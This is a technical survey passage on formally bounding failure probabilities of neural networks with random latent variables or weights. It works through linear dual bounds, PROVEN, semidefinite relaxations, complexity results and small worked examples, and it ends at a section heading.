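# Formal verification of probabilistic properties for neural networks with latent random variables

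## Networks with a latent random variable and the properties to be proved

Formal verification of a neural network means proving, by calculation on the network's weights, that its outputs obey a stated rule for every input in a stated set. The rule might be that a small change to a photograph never changes its label, or that an aircraft's controller never advises a turn towards an intruder. Most of this work concerns deterministic networks, which always return the same output for the same input. Other networks draw random numbers every time they run, so the same input can give a good output on one run and a bad one on the next. For these networks, it is useful to prove an upper limit on the probability of a bad output.

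The latent variable, z, is random, and the conditioning input, x, is everything else the network receives. The decoder, f(x, z), is the network that turns the two into an output. Once z has a value, the decoder is an ordinary deterministic network. In *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018) set out the verification problem for such decoders. They take z to be a vector of independent standard normal numbers and f to be a stack of layers, each combining a linear map with a simple nonlinearity applied to each number separately. A common choice is the ReLU, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

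### Where the random variable comes from

*Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models* (Sohn, Yan and Lee, 2015) introduced the conditional variational autoencoder for tasks in which one input has several right answers. In one experiment, the network was given a quarter of a handwritten digit and had to fill in the rest. A conventional network could give only one completion, which was often blurred. The autoencoder gave a different completion for each draw of the latent variable z, and some draws changed the digit, from a 3 to a 5 or from a 4 to a 9.

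In that model a further network computes the distribution of z from x, so z is not standard normal. The standard remedy is to write z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal, and to treat the shift and scaling as part of the decoder. If μ and σ are constants, the decoder's first linear layer absorbs them. If they depend on x, the decoder contains the product σ(x)ε, and Dvijotham and colleagues left such products to later work.

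The generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN) also maps noise to samples. It is trained against a second network, which learns to tell generated samples from real ones. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) draws z from a standard normal distribution and conditions the generator on the object's class, so X is a list of labels. Other GANs use uniform noise between −1 and 1.

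A neural process uses a single draw of z for all its predictions on one curve, whereas a conditional variational autoencoder draws a fresh z for every output. Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Processes*, model a random function as F(x) = g(x, z), where z fixes the whole function. The user supplies a few known points of an unknown curve. An encoder network turns each point into a vector, the average of these vectors sets the mean and spread of z, and the decoder then predicts the curve at any new x. *NPBoost* (2026) describes the same design in current use. Given z, the decoder returns a separate mean and variance for each target, and the predictions depend on one another only through the shared z. A property of f(x, z) in such a model is usually a property of the predicted mean. Covering the observation noise as well would require adding it to z as another coordinate.

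Networks with random weights are also latent-variable networks. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and a dropout network switches units off at random. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, treat both as stacks of random layers. The latent variable is then the weight vector, which complicates verification because each random weight multiplies the signal passing through it and there are very many weights. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, consider only fixed weights because a network typically has far more parameters than inputs.

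### Why a worst-case guarantee over z fails

A conventional verifier would treat z like any other input and look for its worst value, but if z is Gaussian, a worst value may not exist. A Gaussian has positive density at every real number, and a ReLU decoder is piecewise linear, so if its output grows without limit along even one direction in latent space, it eventually passes any threshold. Such extreme draws can produce garbage, as Dvijotham and colleagues point out, but they are very unlikely. A standard normal variable exceeds 6 in absolute value about twice in a billion draws, yet a worst-case verifier gives z = 6 the same weight as z = 0. Adding a sigmoid at the output restores a worst case by keeping every value between 0 and 1, but that worst case is often too close to 0 or 1 to be useful.

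The same problem arises with random weights. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that a typical Bayesian neural network has a weight distribution with unbounded support, so its probability of an unsafe action is never exactly zero. The paper's method restricts the weights to a set and proves that every execution with weights from that set is safe. Unlike methods that give a probability of safety, it guarantees safety, but only for the network with restricted weights.

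People who train image generators already make a similar cut for other reasons. Brock and colleagues took a trained generator and redrew every entry of z whose magnitude exceeded a threshold, which immediately improved individual images but reduced variety. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) offers as a reason that rare regions of the training data are hard for a generator to learn. This is indirect evidence that unusual draws give worse outputs, but there are exceptions. Some of the larger generators produced saturated images when given truncated noise, and only 16% of the models tolerated truncation without a special regularisation, compared with 60% of those trained with it.

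In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso argue that a deterministic network with random inputs may reasonably count as robust if it misbehaves only on very unlikely inputs. A single counterexample then no longer refutes the property.

### The property and three uses of it

The property therefore limits a probability over z and keeps the worst case for x alone:

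for every x in X, P(f(x, z) ≥ 0) ≤ ε.

X is the set of conditioning inputs the guarantee must cover, and ε is the failure probability the user will tolerate. The output f(x, z) is a single number here, and the network fails when f(x, z) ≥ 0. When the decoder returns a vector y, Dvijotham and colleagues use cᵀy + d, with chosen coefficients c and d. This adds one linear layer to the network, so assuming a scalar output loses no generality.

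An upper limit a on the output is the simplest case: failure is f(x, z) − a ≥ 0. Other properties compare the outputs at several inputs, and for these the trick is to stack the inputs into one long vector and run a copy of the decoder on each. For a function that should increase, take x = (x₁, x₂) with x₁ ≤ x₂ and c = (1, −1). Failure is then

f(x₁, z) − f(x₂, z) ≥ 0.

Midpoint convexity means that the value halfway between two points is at most the average of the values at those points. For continuous functions it is equivalent to convexity. The stack is x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2, the coefficients are ½, ½ and −1, and failure is

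½ f(x₁, z) + ½ f(x₂, z) − f((x₁ + x₂)/2, z) ≥ 0,

with one correction to the sign. A convex function makes this expression positive or zero, so the inequality as Dvijotham and colleagues print it describes failure of concavity. To verify convexity one reverses the coefficients, to −½, −½ and 1.

If x₁ = x₂, both differences are zero for every z, so a rule that counts zero as failure gives a failure probability of 1. To avoid this, the user has to keep the two points apart or set d to a small negative tolerance. Only the tolerance helps where the function is flat or straight.

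All copies in the stack receive the same z. This is correct for a neural process, because each draw of z defines one function and monotonicity is a property of that function. For a conditional variational autoencoder that draws a new z for every output, the stacked property would compare two outputs that the model never produces together, so the verifier would need a separate latent variable for each copy.

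### One input at a time, or all inputs at once

A neural process can satisfy the monotonicity property for every pair (x₁, x₂) and still produce hardly any monotone functions, because each draw may fail at a different pair. The property limits the pointwise failure probability, which is the maximum over x in X of the probability that the output fails at x. The joint failure probability is the probability that a draw fails for at least one x in X.

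The highest failure probability of any single input can differ by almost 1 from the probability that a draw of z makes some input fail. For example, suppose x lies in [−3, 3], z is standard normal, and failure means that |x − z| is below 0.1. The input most likely to fail is x = 0, which fails when z is between −0.1 and 0.1, with probability 0.080. But some x in the interval fails whenever z is between −3.1 and 3.1, which has probability 0.998.

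The pointwise number is the relevant one if the network draws a new z for each query and whoever chooses x does not know z, because it is then the chance of failure on that query. The joint number is relevant if the network uses one draw of z for many inputs, or if an attacker can study the network after z is drawn and before choosing x.

Much of the literature on random weights uses the joint form. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) define safety as the probability that the drawn network maps every point of an input set into the safe region. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same definition. Wicker and colleagues also note that joint safety is never larger than the smallest pointwise safety, since a draw that is safe everywhere is safe at each x. An upper bound on the joint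 failure probability is therefore also an upper bound on the pointwise one, but a pointwise bound does not necessarily bound the joint probability. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) covers both the joint probability and the smallest value over x of the network's average output. Because that average pools many draws, a certificate for it does not limit how often a single draw fails.

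### What a verifier can promise

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false bound. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question in its class. Boetius and colleagues first define both terms for deterministic networks, where a sound verifier produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, then extend them to probabilities. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful. A program that always returns "the failure probability is at most 1" is sound, but its bound is true of every network.

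Many sound methods return a lower and an upper bound on the probability. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its goal this way, as a guaranteed range for the probability of safe behaviour. The property holds if the whole range for the failure probability is at or below ε, and it is false if the whole range is above ε. If ε falls inside the range, the verifier has to refine the range or stop without an answer. When the true probability equals ε exactly, bounds that only approach it may never decide the question, so claims of completeness normally include a condition that excludes such cases.

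A confidence guarantee is a weaker kind of guarantee because it comes from random samples and has a small stated probability of being wrong. This probability is separate from ε, which applies to the network's own random draws. Boetius and colleagues call methods that give this guarantee "probably sound".

### Why exact answers are out of reach

Suppose first that z is fixed. Deciding whether some x in X makes the output fail is then NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means that every known algorithm takes exponential time on some instances. Guy Katz and colleagues announced this result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired gaps in the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. A problem in NP must have a short certificate for each "yes" answer. The 2017 proof used the failing input as the certificate, but didn't show that it could be written with few enough digits. Sälzer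 and Lange instead record whether each ReLU passes its input on or returns zero. Given that pattern, the rest is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty is in finding the right pattern, since n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

A small input does not make the problem easy in general either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer, provided the network may be deep. The proof encodes n true-or-false values in the base-4 digits of that input, using only the digits 1 and 3. This leaves gaps between the encodings, which a continuous function needs to tell the two digits apart. The problem is solvable in polynomial time for one neuron per layer,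 and its complexity is open for two or three neurons per layer.

Computing a probability adds a counting problem. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) study the number of unsafe inputs on a finite grid and the violation rate, which is the share of grid points that are unsafe. In their toy network with two inputs, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points are unsafe, a rate of 87.7%. They prove that exact counting is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, rather than deciding whether one exists. Their proof matches each satisfying assignment of a logical formula with exactly one unsafe input. The violation rate is the failure probability under a uniform distribution, so Boetius and colleagues conclude that probabilistic verification in general is #P-hard.

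For a ReLU decoder with Gaussian z and fixed x, each activation pattern corresponds to a polytope in latent space, and the failure probability is the total Gaussian mass of the unsafe parts of these polytopes. The difficulty lies in computing this mass and finding the x that maximizes it. Hardness results do not rule out useful bounds, because they describe the worst instances and exact answers. Boetius and colleagues add that these results do not determine which problems are solvable in practice.

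### A small network and three tools

One network is small enough to check every bound by hand:

f(x, z) = ReLU(x + z) − 2, with x in [0, 0.5] and z standard normal.

The network fails when x + z ≥ 2, that is, when z ≥ 2 − x. The probability of this rises with x, from 0.0228 at x = 0 to P(z ≥ 1.5) = 0.0668 at x = 0.5. The exact pointwise failure probability is therefore 0.0668. The joint failure probability is the same, because a draw of z that fails at any x in the interval also fails at x = 0.5. Every sound upper bound for this network is at least 0.0668, and the difference is how loose the bound is.

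Verification methods for larger networks rest on a few elementary tools, most of which need a bounded range for z. Take −1 ≤ z ≤ 1 as the truncation box. A draw lands outside it with probability 0.317, and a sound bound has to add that amount. Interval bounds carry a lowest and a highest value through the network, one operation at a time:

x + z lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5;

ReLU(x + z) lies between 0 and 1.5, so f(x, z) lies between −2 and −0.5.

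No draw inside the box fails, so the failure probability is at most 0.317. This bound is correct but almost five times the exact value. The wider box −3 ≤ z ≤ 3 leaves only 0.003 of the probability outside, but the interval for f then runs from −2 to 1.5. Because this interval contains zero, the calculation cannot rule out failure for any draw inside the box.

Interval bounds also ignore the dependence between quantities that share a variable, which makes them especially loose for stacked properties. For the copies at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5, with z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) can be as high as 1 and ReLU(0.5 + z) as low as 0, so the interval upper bound on ReLU(z) − ReLU(0.5 + z) is 1. But no single z gives both values, and the true maximum is 0.

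Linear bounds keep z in the formula. If t lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of ReLU(t) lies below the straight line that joins its two end points. This upper line is part of the linear relaxation of the ReLU, and for t = x + z between −1 and 1.5 it gives

ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l) = 1.5(t + 1)/2.5 = 0.6t + 0.6;

f(x, z) ≤ 0.6(x + z) − 1.4.

The largest value of this bound is again −0.5, at x + z = 1.5, but the bound varies with z and is lower elsewhere. Any line αt with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on ReLU(t). In the stacked comparison, ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.5 and ReLU(0.5 + z) ≥ 0.5(0.5 + z), so the difference is at most 0.25, compared with 1 from intervals.

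Weak duality provides upper bounds on a maximum. One drops a constraint and adds a penalty to the objective: the amount by which the constraint is broken, times a weight called the multiplier. Wherever the constraint holds, the penalty is zero and the objective has its old value, so the new maximum cannot be smaller than the old one. This is true for every choice of multiplier. Fix z = 0 in the small network and ask how large f can be. The constraint is t = x, the multiplier is λ, and x and t now range separately over [0, 0.5] and [−1, 1.5]:

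max f(x, 0) ≤ max over x and t of ReLU(t) − 2 + λ(x − t);

with λ = 0 the right side is −0.5, and with λ = 0.6 it is 0.6 − 2 + 0.3 = −1.1.

The true maximum is −1.5. A multiplier of 1 brings the bound back to −0.5, and the best multiplier, 0.6, still leaves a gap of 0.4. A poor multiplier loosens the bound but keeps it sound, so a verifier can search for good multipliers with any numerical method. Dvijotham and colleagues leave z free in the penalty, and the bound on the output becomes a bound on the failure probability.

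## Bounding the failure probability with a linear dual

Dvijotham and colleagues leave z free in the penalty, so their upper bound on the output is a constant plus a linear function of z. Because z is a Gaussian vector, this bound is also Gaussian, and the probability that it reaches zero has an exact formula. Adding the probability that z is too extreme for the bound to apply gives an upper bound on the failure probability.

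### An upper bound that is linear in z

The method starts with a truncation box, which gives each coordinate of z a lowest value α and a highest value β. X is a box too, so bound propagation can start from both and compute a range for every hidden value. Write v₁, v₂ and so on for the values at successive layers, V for the first-layer weights that multiply z, and hₖ for the nonlinearity. The decoder is then

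v₁ = W₀x + Vz + b₀;

vₖ₊₁ = Wₖhₖ(vₖ) + bₖ for k = 1 to n − 1, with f(x, z) = vₙ.

The ranges are lₖ ≤ vₖ ≤ uₖ, and they hold for every x in X and every z in the box.

Next, the method drops the equations that tie each hidden layer to the layer before it. A penalty λₖᵀ(Wₖhₖ(vₖ) + bₖ − vₖ₊₁) replaces each equation, and the first layer gets λ₀ᵀ(W₀x + Vz + b₀ − v₁). The hidden values may now vary independently within their ranges. Collecting the terms that contain the same vₖ gives the dual bound:

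G(λ, z) = ν₀ᵀz + max over x in X of (W₀ᵀλ₀)ᵀx

+ Σₖ max over vₖ between lₖ and uₖ of [(Wₖᵀλₖ)ᵀhₖ(vₖ) − λₖ₋₁ᵀvₖ] + Σₖ λₖᵀbₖ.

The sum of maxima runs from k = 1 to n − 1, the sum of bias terms starts at k = 0, and λₙ₋₁ = 1. The coefficient of z is ν₀ = Vᵀλ₀, where V is the matrix of the first layer's latent weights. Dvijotham and colleagues define νₖ as Wₖᵀλₖ for all layers, but at k = 0 that would give the coefficient of x, so the z term needs this separate definition.

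Computing G takes little compute because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so each maximum splits into problems with one unknown. For a ReLU, the expression to maximize has two linear pieces, so its maximum is at an end of the range or at zero. The particular draw of the latent variable affects G only through ν₀ᵀz, since the ranges depend on the box as a whole.

By weak duality, f(x, z) ≤ G(λ, z) for every x in X, every z in the box and every choice of λ.

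The construction comes from *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, in which Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) study deterministic networks. They show that the worst-case bound is a convex function of the multipliers, so a simple descent method can find the best ones. They also prove that, for ReLU networks, the best multipliers give only the same bound as the linear program that replaces every ReLU with its linear relaxation. Optimizing the multipliers therefore cannot remove any looseness in that relaxation.

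### From the linear bound to a probability

Let A be the event that the output fails at a given x, B the event that z lies in the box, and C the event that G(λ, z) ≥ 0. Inside the box, failure implies C. Outside it nothing is known, so the proof counts every draw there as a failure:

P(A) ≤ P(C and B) + P(not B) ≤ P(C) + P(not B).

To compute P(C), write g(λ) for the part of G that does not contain z. The remaining part, ν₀ᵀz, is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖ν₀‖, the length of the vector ν₀. Hence G ≥ 0 exactly when a standard normal variable is at least −g(λ)/‖ν₀‖, and the theorem of Dvijotham and colleagues follows:

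P(f(x, z) ≥ 0) ≤ ½ erfc(−g(λ)/(√2 ‖ν₀‖)) + P(z outside [α, β]).

Here erfc is the complementary error function, and ½ erfc(s/√2) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds s.

The box term is also easy to compute because the coordinates of z are independent, but it grows with the number of coordinates. A single coordinate falls outside the range from −3 to 3 in 0.27% of draws. With 64 coordinates, at least one falls outside in 16% of draws. Reducing the box term to 0.005 would require extending all 64 ranges to about ±3.95, and wider ranges loosen every layer's bounds.

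Gradient descent tunes the multipliers λ and the two corners of the box, α and β. Dvijotham and colleagues write β = α + η² and search over η, which keeps β from falling below α without an explicit constraint. Since lₖ and uₖ depend on the box, the gradient must also pass through the bound propagation. A poor choice of multipliers or box loosens the bound but does not make it unsound.

The search problem is not convex, but Dvijotham and colleagues report that gradient descent solves it efficiently in practice. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the box. For a fixed box, g(λ) is convex and ν₀ is linear in λ, so the multipliers that bring the tail term to or below any given level under ½ form a convex set. This follows from their formula, though they do not state it. One could therefore reliably find the best λ for a given box by bisection on the level, and use local search only for the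 box.

### The bound on the small network

For f(x, z) = ReLU(x + z) − 2, with x between 0 and 0.5, there is one hidden value, t = x + z, and one multiplier, λ. The dual bound is

G(λ, z) = λz + 0.5λ − 2 + max over t of [ReLU(t) − λt], for λ between 0 and 1.

With the box [−3, 3], t ranges from −3 to 3.5. The bracket equals 3λ at the lower end and 3.5(1 − λ) at the upper end. The best λ makes the two equal, which gives λ = 3.5/6.5 = 0.538 and G = 0.538z − 0.115. G is nonnegative when z ≥ 0.214, which has probability 0.415. Adding the probability of 0.003 outside the box gives 0.418, more than six times the exact value of 0.0668.

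The same calculation for four boxes gives:

| Truncation box | λ | G(λ, z) | P(G ≥ 0) | P(z outside) | Failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, 3] | 0.538 | 0.538z − 0.115 | 0.415 | 0.003 | 0.418 |
| [−1.5, 3] | 0.7 | 0.7z − 0.6 | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.264 |
| [−3, 1.5] | 0.4 | 0.4z − 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.068 | 0.135 |
| [−3, 1.49] | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

Raising the lower end of the box from −3 to −1.5 improves the bound, even though it discards 7% of the draws, none of which cause a failure. The shorter range for t makes the ReLU relaxation tighter, which more than offsets the discarded draws.

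The box [−3, 1.5] shows how replacing P(C and B) with P(C) in the proof loosens the bound. Here G reaches zero exactly when z ≥ 1.5, and those draws already lie outside the box, so the formula counts their probability of 0.067 twice. Keeping P(C and B) would give 0.068 instead of 0.135. For the box [−3, 3], it would lower the bound by only 0.001. The excess is never larger than P(z outside), since all the mass counted twice lies there. Dvijotham and colleagues accept the looser bound to get a closed formula. With several latent coordinates, the Gaussian mass in the part of a box cut off by a slanted plane has no comparably simple expression.

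Lowering β from 1.5 to 1.49 removes the double count. The output inside the box is then at most −0.01, so setting λ = 0 proves that no draw in the box fails. The erfc formula divides by zero at λ = 0, but a tiny positive multiplier has the same effect. As α goes to minus infinity and β rises to 1.5 from below, the failure bound approaches the exact value, 0.0668.

With λ = 0 the method reduces to interval bounds on a well-chosen box, which works here because the failing draws form a half-line and one side of the box can be placed at its endpoint. In higher dimensions a box seldom fits so well. For example, the decoder f(z) = (z₁ + … + z₁₀)/√10 − 3 has ten latent coordinates and no hidden layer. It fails when (z₁ + … + z₁₀)/√10, a standard normal variable, is at least 3, which happens with probability 0.00135. The dual bound equals f and needs no box, so it gives exactly 0.00135. Intervals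 alone can exclude failure only if the box's ten upper limits average at most 0.949, and even the best such box leaves 85% of the draws outside.

### The bound covers all conditioning inputs at once

Dvijotham and colleagues state the theorem as a bound on the pointwise failure probability, for one x at a time. A small change to their proof shows that the same right-hand side is also an upper bound on the joint failure probability, which is a stronger result. G(λ, z) does not depend on x, and for each z in the box it is at least as large as f(x, z) for all x in X. So if a draw in the box fails at any x in X, then G(λ, z) ≥ 0. Each inequality in the proof therefore still holds when A is redefined as the event that the output fails at some x in X.

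A user who needs one draw of z to behave well at many inputs gets that guarantee without extra work. The bound can be too loose for a user who needs only the pointwise guarantee, because no choice of λ, α and β can bring it below the joint probability. In the earlier example, where failure means |x − z| < 0.1 and x lies in [−3, 3], the pointwise probability is 0.080, but the method cannot certify a bound below 0.998.

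Using smaller sets of inputs narrows the difference between the joint and pointwise probabilities. Suppose the verifier cuts [−3, 3] into cells of width 0.02 and treats each as its own X. In the cell centred on 0, some x fails when z lies between −0.11 and 0.11, so the joint probability is about 0.088, close to the pointwise probability of 0.080. The largest of the cells' bounds is an upper bound on the pointwise probability for the whole interval, and their sum is an upper bound on the joint probability.

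However, the linear dual does not reach 0.088 in that cell. It certifies the draws inside the box where G(λ, z) < 0, and these form a convex set because the box and the region G < 0 are both convex. In one dimension this set is an interval, and since it cannot contain failing draws, it must lie entirely to one side of them. It therefore contains at most 45.6% of the probability, so the method's bound is at least 0.544, again by derivation. More cells in x would not help much, because the failing draws would still be in the middle of the distribution with safe draws on both sides. Certifying both sides requires either a bound that curves with z, which nonlinear multipliers can provide, or separate bounds on separate pieces of latent space.

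### The neural-process experiment

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the method on a neural process trained on the cumulative distribution functions of beta distributions with varying parameters. A cumulative distribution function gives the probability that a random quantity is at most x, so it never decreases and stays between 0 and 1. The decoder was a fully connected ReLU network with three hidden layers of 64 units.

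At test time, the neural process received a few points from a curve it had not seen. For each cell [δ, δ + 0.02] of target inputs, the verifier searched for the smallest a such that the prediction is at most a with probability at least 0.99 (ε = 0.01). It also searched for the largest b such that the prediction is at least b with the same probability. The threshold a enters the dual bound only as a constant, so for a given λ and box, the smallest provable a follows directly from a normal quantile.

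Both limits rose with δ, broadly as they should for a cumulative distribution function. This does not prove that the sampled functions increase, because individual curves could still dip between the rising limits, and the experiment did not apply the monotonicity property that the paper defines. Dvijotham and colleagues also did not compare the limits with sampled probabilities. A few thousand draws of z would have given a good estimate of the true 99% level in each cell. Without that estimate, we cannot tell whether the certified limits are close to the true level or far above it.

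Because the bound is joint, each upper limit holds across its whole cell for at least 99% of drawn functions. But the failure bounds add up across cells. If 50 cells cover the interval from 0 to 1, the total is 0.5, so the proof guarantees only that at least half of the drawn functions stay below all 50 upper limits. A 99% guarantee for the whole curve would require ε = 0.0002 in each cell.

### Tail probabilities of linear bounds

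In *PROVEN*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018) arrived at nearly the same calculation while studying ordinary classifiers with random noise added to the input. They describe the method of Dvijotham and colleagues as similar to theirs, except that its randomness comes from a Gaussian latent variable inside a generative model.

PROVEN starts from the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. A negative margin means the classifier ranks the rival above the correct class. Bound-propagation programs such as CROWN already compute a linear function Ax + d that lies below the margin for every input within distance r of the original image, measured by the largest change to any pixel. A conventional verifier takes the minimum of this function over all those inputs. PROVEN instead computes the probability that the function is positive under the noise, which is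 a lower bound on the probability that the margin is positive.

On the small network with the box [−3, 3], the linear upper bound on the ReLU, maximized over x, gives 0.538z − 0.115, the same function as the dual. PROVEN uses the coefficients from the bound-propagation program unchanged, whereas Dvijotham and colleagues tune theirs to reduce the failure probability.

The method accepts two kinds of noise. If the pixels vary independently and symmetrically and never move by more than r, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of bounded random terms strays from its mean, gives

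P(margin ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−μ²/(2r²‖A‖²)),

where μ is the value of the linear function at the original image and has to be positive. If μ is zero or negative, the bound is vacuous. This is a sound bound on a probability. Weng and colleagues call it a "confidence", but it does not come from random samples.

For Gaussian noise the guarantee is weaker, because the linear function is valid only within distance r and Gaussian noise is unbounded. Weng and colleagues cap the variance so that 99.7% of the noise stays within range, and they give the resulting probabilities as approximations. Unlike Dvijotham and colleagues, they do not add the probability that the noise falls outside this range to the failure bound. This omission matters a great deal in high dimensions, because the figure of 99.7% within three standard deviations applies to one coordinate. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels.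 If each pixel's noise is independent with standard deviation r/3, all 784 stay within range in only 12% of draws, and a sound bound would have to add the other 88%.

The main experiments used bounded noise on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Weng and colleagues compared the largest r that a worst-case verifier could certify with the largest r at which PROVEN could certify a correct answer with probability 99.99%, averaged over ten images. On an MNIST network of two layers with 1,024 neurons each, r rose from 0.0316 to 0.0556, a gain of 76%. The gain was 34% with four such layers and 11% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. PROVEN needed little extra computation, just a few binary searches after the bound propagation.

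Allowing a higher failure probability barely increased r. Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% raised r from 0.0556 to 0.0582 on the two-layer network and from 0.00209 to 0.00210 on the seven-layer network. This is probably because a weighted sum of hundreds of independent pixels hardly varies, so nearly all of the certified probability disappears once μ reaches zero. The looseness of the linear bound at the original image then limits r, and a larger ε does not tighten that bound.

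### Confidence ellipsoids and semidefinite programs

*Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) requires the least information about the noise. For a Gaussian input, it uses an ellipsoid around the mean that contains the input with probability p. For any other distribution, it needs only the mean and covariance, from which Chebyshev's inequality gives a larger ellipsoid with the same guarantee. If the network maps the entire ellipsoid into the safe region, the output is safe with probability at least p.

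Checking this is a worst-case problem, and they relax it with quadratic constraints. The equation y = ReLU(t) is equivalent to three conditions: y ≥ t, y ≥ 0 and y² = ty. For each pair of neurons they add the condition

(yⱼ − yᵢ)² ≤ (yⱼ − yᵢ)(tⱼ − tᵢ),

which is true because a ReLU never decreases and never has a slope above 1. It links neurons to one another, whereas the linear relaxation treats each ReLU separately. A weighted combination of these conditions leads to a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix, and its solution is the smallest output ellipsoid that the relaxation can prove.

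In many cases, the ellipsoid loosens the bound more than the relaxation does. In the small network with x at its worst value of 0.5, the interval has to stop short of z = 1.5. Because it is centred on zero, it must stop at −1.5 as well, so even a perfect relaxation gives a failure bound of 0.134, twice the exact value. With only the mean and variance known, the bound is 1/1.5² = 0.444. The bound gets looser as the dimension grows. In the ten-coordinate decoder that fails beyond three standard deviations in one direction, the largest safe ball misses 53% of the draws, compared with the true failure probability of 0.00135. The proof treats all of the mass outside the ball as failure, although the decoder is safe on nearly all of it.

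Fazlyab and colleagues tested networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons with random weights. They plotted the 95% output ellipsoid with 10,000 sampled outputs. For deeper networks, the method can proceed layer by layer, but only if no layer is wider than the one before it and the weight matrices have full rank. Decoders often break the width condition because they expand a short latent vector into a larger output. For those networks, Fazlyab and colleagues instead use a single matrix inequality covering all the layers.

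### Speed and success on larger networks

In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) tested their own splitting method, PROVEN and the semidefinite method on the same problems. They reimplemented PROVEN because its code is not public. Each method had 120 seconds per problem to decide whether a classifier keeps its answer with probability at least 0.95 under Gaussian input noise, and the test used 30 images per network.

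PROVEN took at most 0.05 seconds on average on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but its success rate dropped quickly with depth. On fully connected MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer, it settled 70% of the problems with two hidden layers, 23% with six and 17% with ten. Most of the remaining problems were solvable, but the linear bounds were too loose to decide them. Splitting settled all the remaining problems for the two shallower networks and 97% of all problems for the deepest.

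The semidefinite method ran out of memory on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 problem, on a machine with 64 GB. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs, it reached the time limit every time. It also did poorly without a time limit, in a test on toy networks with five inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons. Sampling indicated that the property was true in 24 cases, of which the semidefinite method proved none and PROVEN proved four. The shape of the confidence region probably accounts for part of this. In five dimensions, a 95% ball has a radius of 3.3 standard deviations, so the method has to prove safety that far out in all directions, even though a half-space of failing inputs has a probability below 5% once it is 1.64 standard deviations away.

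Wang and Tsiotras did not test the dual method of Dvijotham and colleagues. PROVEN's results are the closest evidence of how it would scale, because both methods rely on one linear bound over one box. Tuned multipliers should make the dual method tighter but slower than PROVEN, though nobody has measured by how much on these problems.

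## Duals whose multipliers are functions

The linear dual attaches one number to each neuron's equation and relies on a Gaussian z that enters at the first layer. Berrada and colleagues replace these numbers with one function per layer. Their dual allows randomness in any layer, including random weights, and bounds the pointwise failure probability directly. But the functions that are easy to compute with often give loose bounds.

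### Equations between distributions

X₀ is the network's input, X₁ to X_{K−1} are the values at successive layers, and X_K is the output. Each layer may be random. Given the value v at layer k, the next value is a draw from a distribution πₖ(· | v). A specification consists of a set P₀ of input distributions and a function ψ that maps the output distribution to a single number. The network meets the specification if ψ is at most 0 for every input distribution in P₀.

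For the property P(f(x, z) ≥ 0) ≤ ε, P₀ contains one point mass for each x in X, and ψ is the failure probability minus ε. The decoder's first layer is random because it adds Vz, and the later layers are deterministic. Dvijotham and colleagues left the case of a latent variable whose spread depends on x to later work. The framework also covers this case, because multiplying σ(x) by a standard normal variable is the same as passing an ordinary activation through a random weight.

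Berrada and colleagues give the example of a variational autoencoder whose expected squared reconstruction error must be at most τ for every image in a set. They did not test this example. By Markov's inequality, a proof that the specification holds would also show that, for each image, the squared error reaches a level r with probability at most τ/r.

If pₖ is the distribution of the values at layer k, consecutive layers satisfy

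pₖ₊₁(y) = ∫ πₖ(y | v) pₖ(v) dv, for every possible value y.

This is a separate equation for each y, so it needs a separate multiplier for each y, and together these form a function λₖ₊₁(y). Dropping the equations and adding the penalties lets each layer choose its distribution independently of the others. The objective is linear in the distribution of each hidden layer, so the best choice puts all the probability on a single value. The search over distributions becomes a search over ordinary vectors. When ψ is the expected value of some function c of the output, the dual bound is

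g(λ) = max over y of [c(y) − λ_K(y)]

+ Σₖ max over v of [E(λₖ₊₁(Xₖ₊₁) | Xₖ = v) − λₖ(v)]

+ max over p₀ in P₀ of E[λ₁(X₁)].

The sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1, and each maximum involves only one layer's values. For a failure probability, c(y) is 1 if y ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise.

### The theorem and its proof

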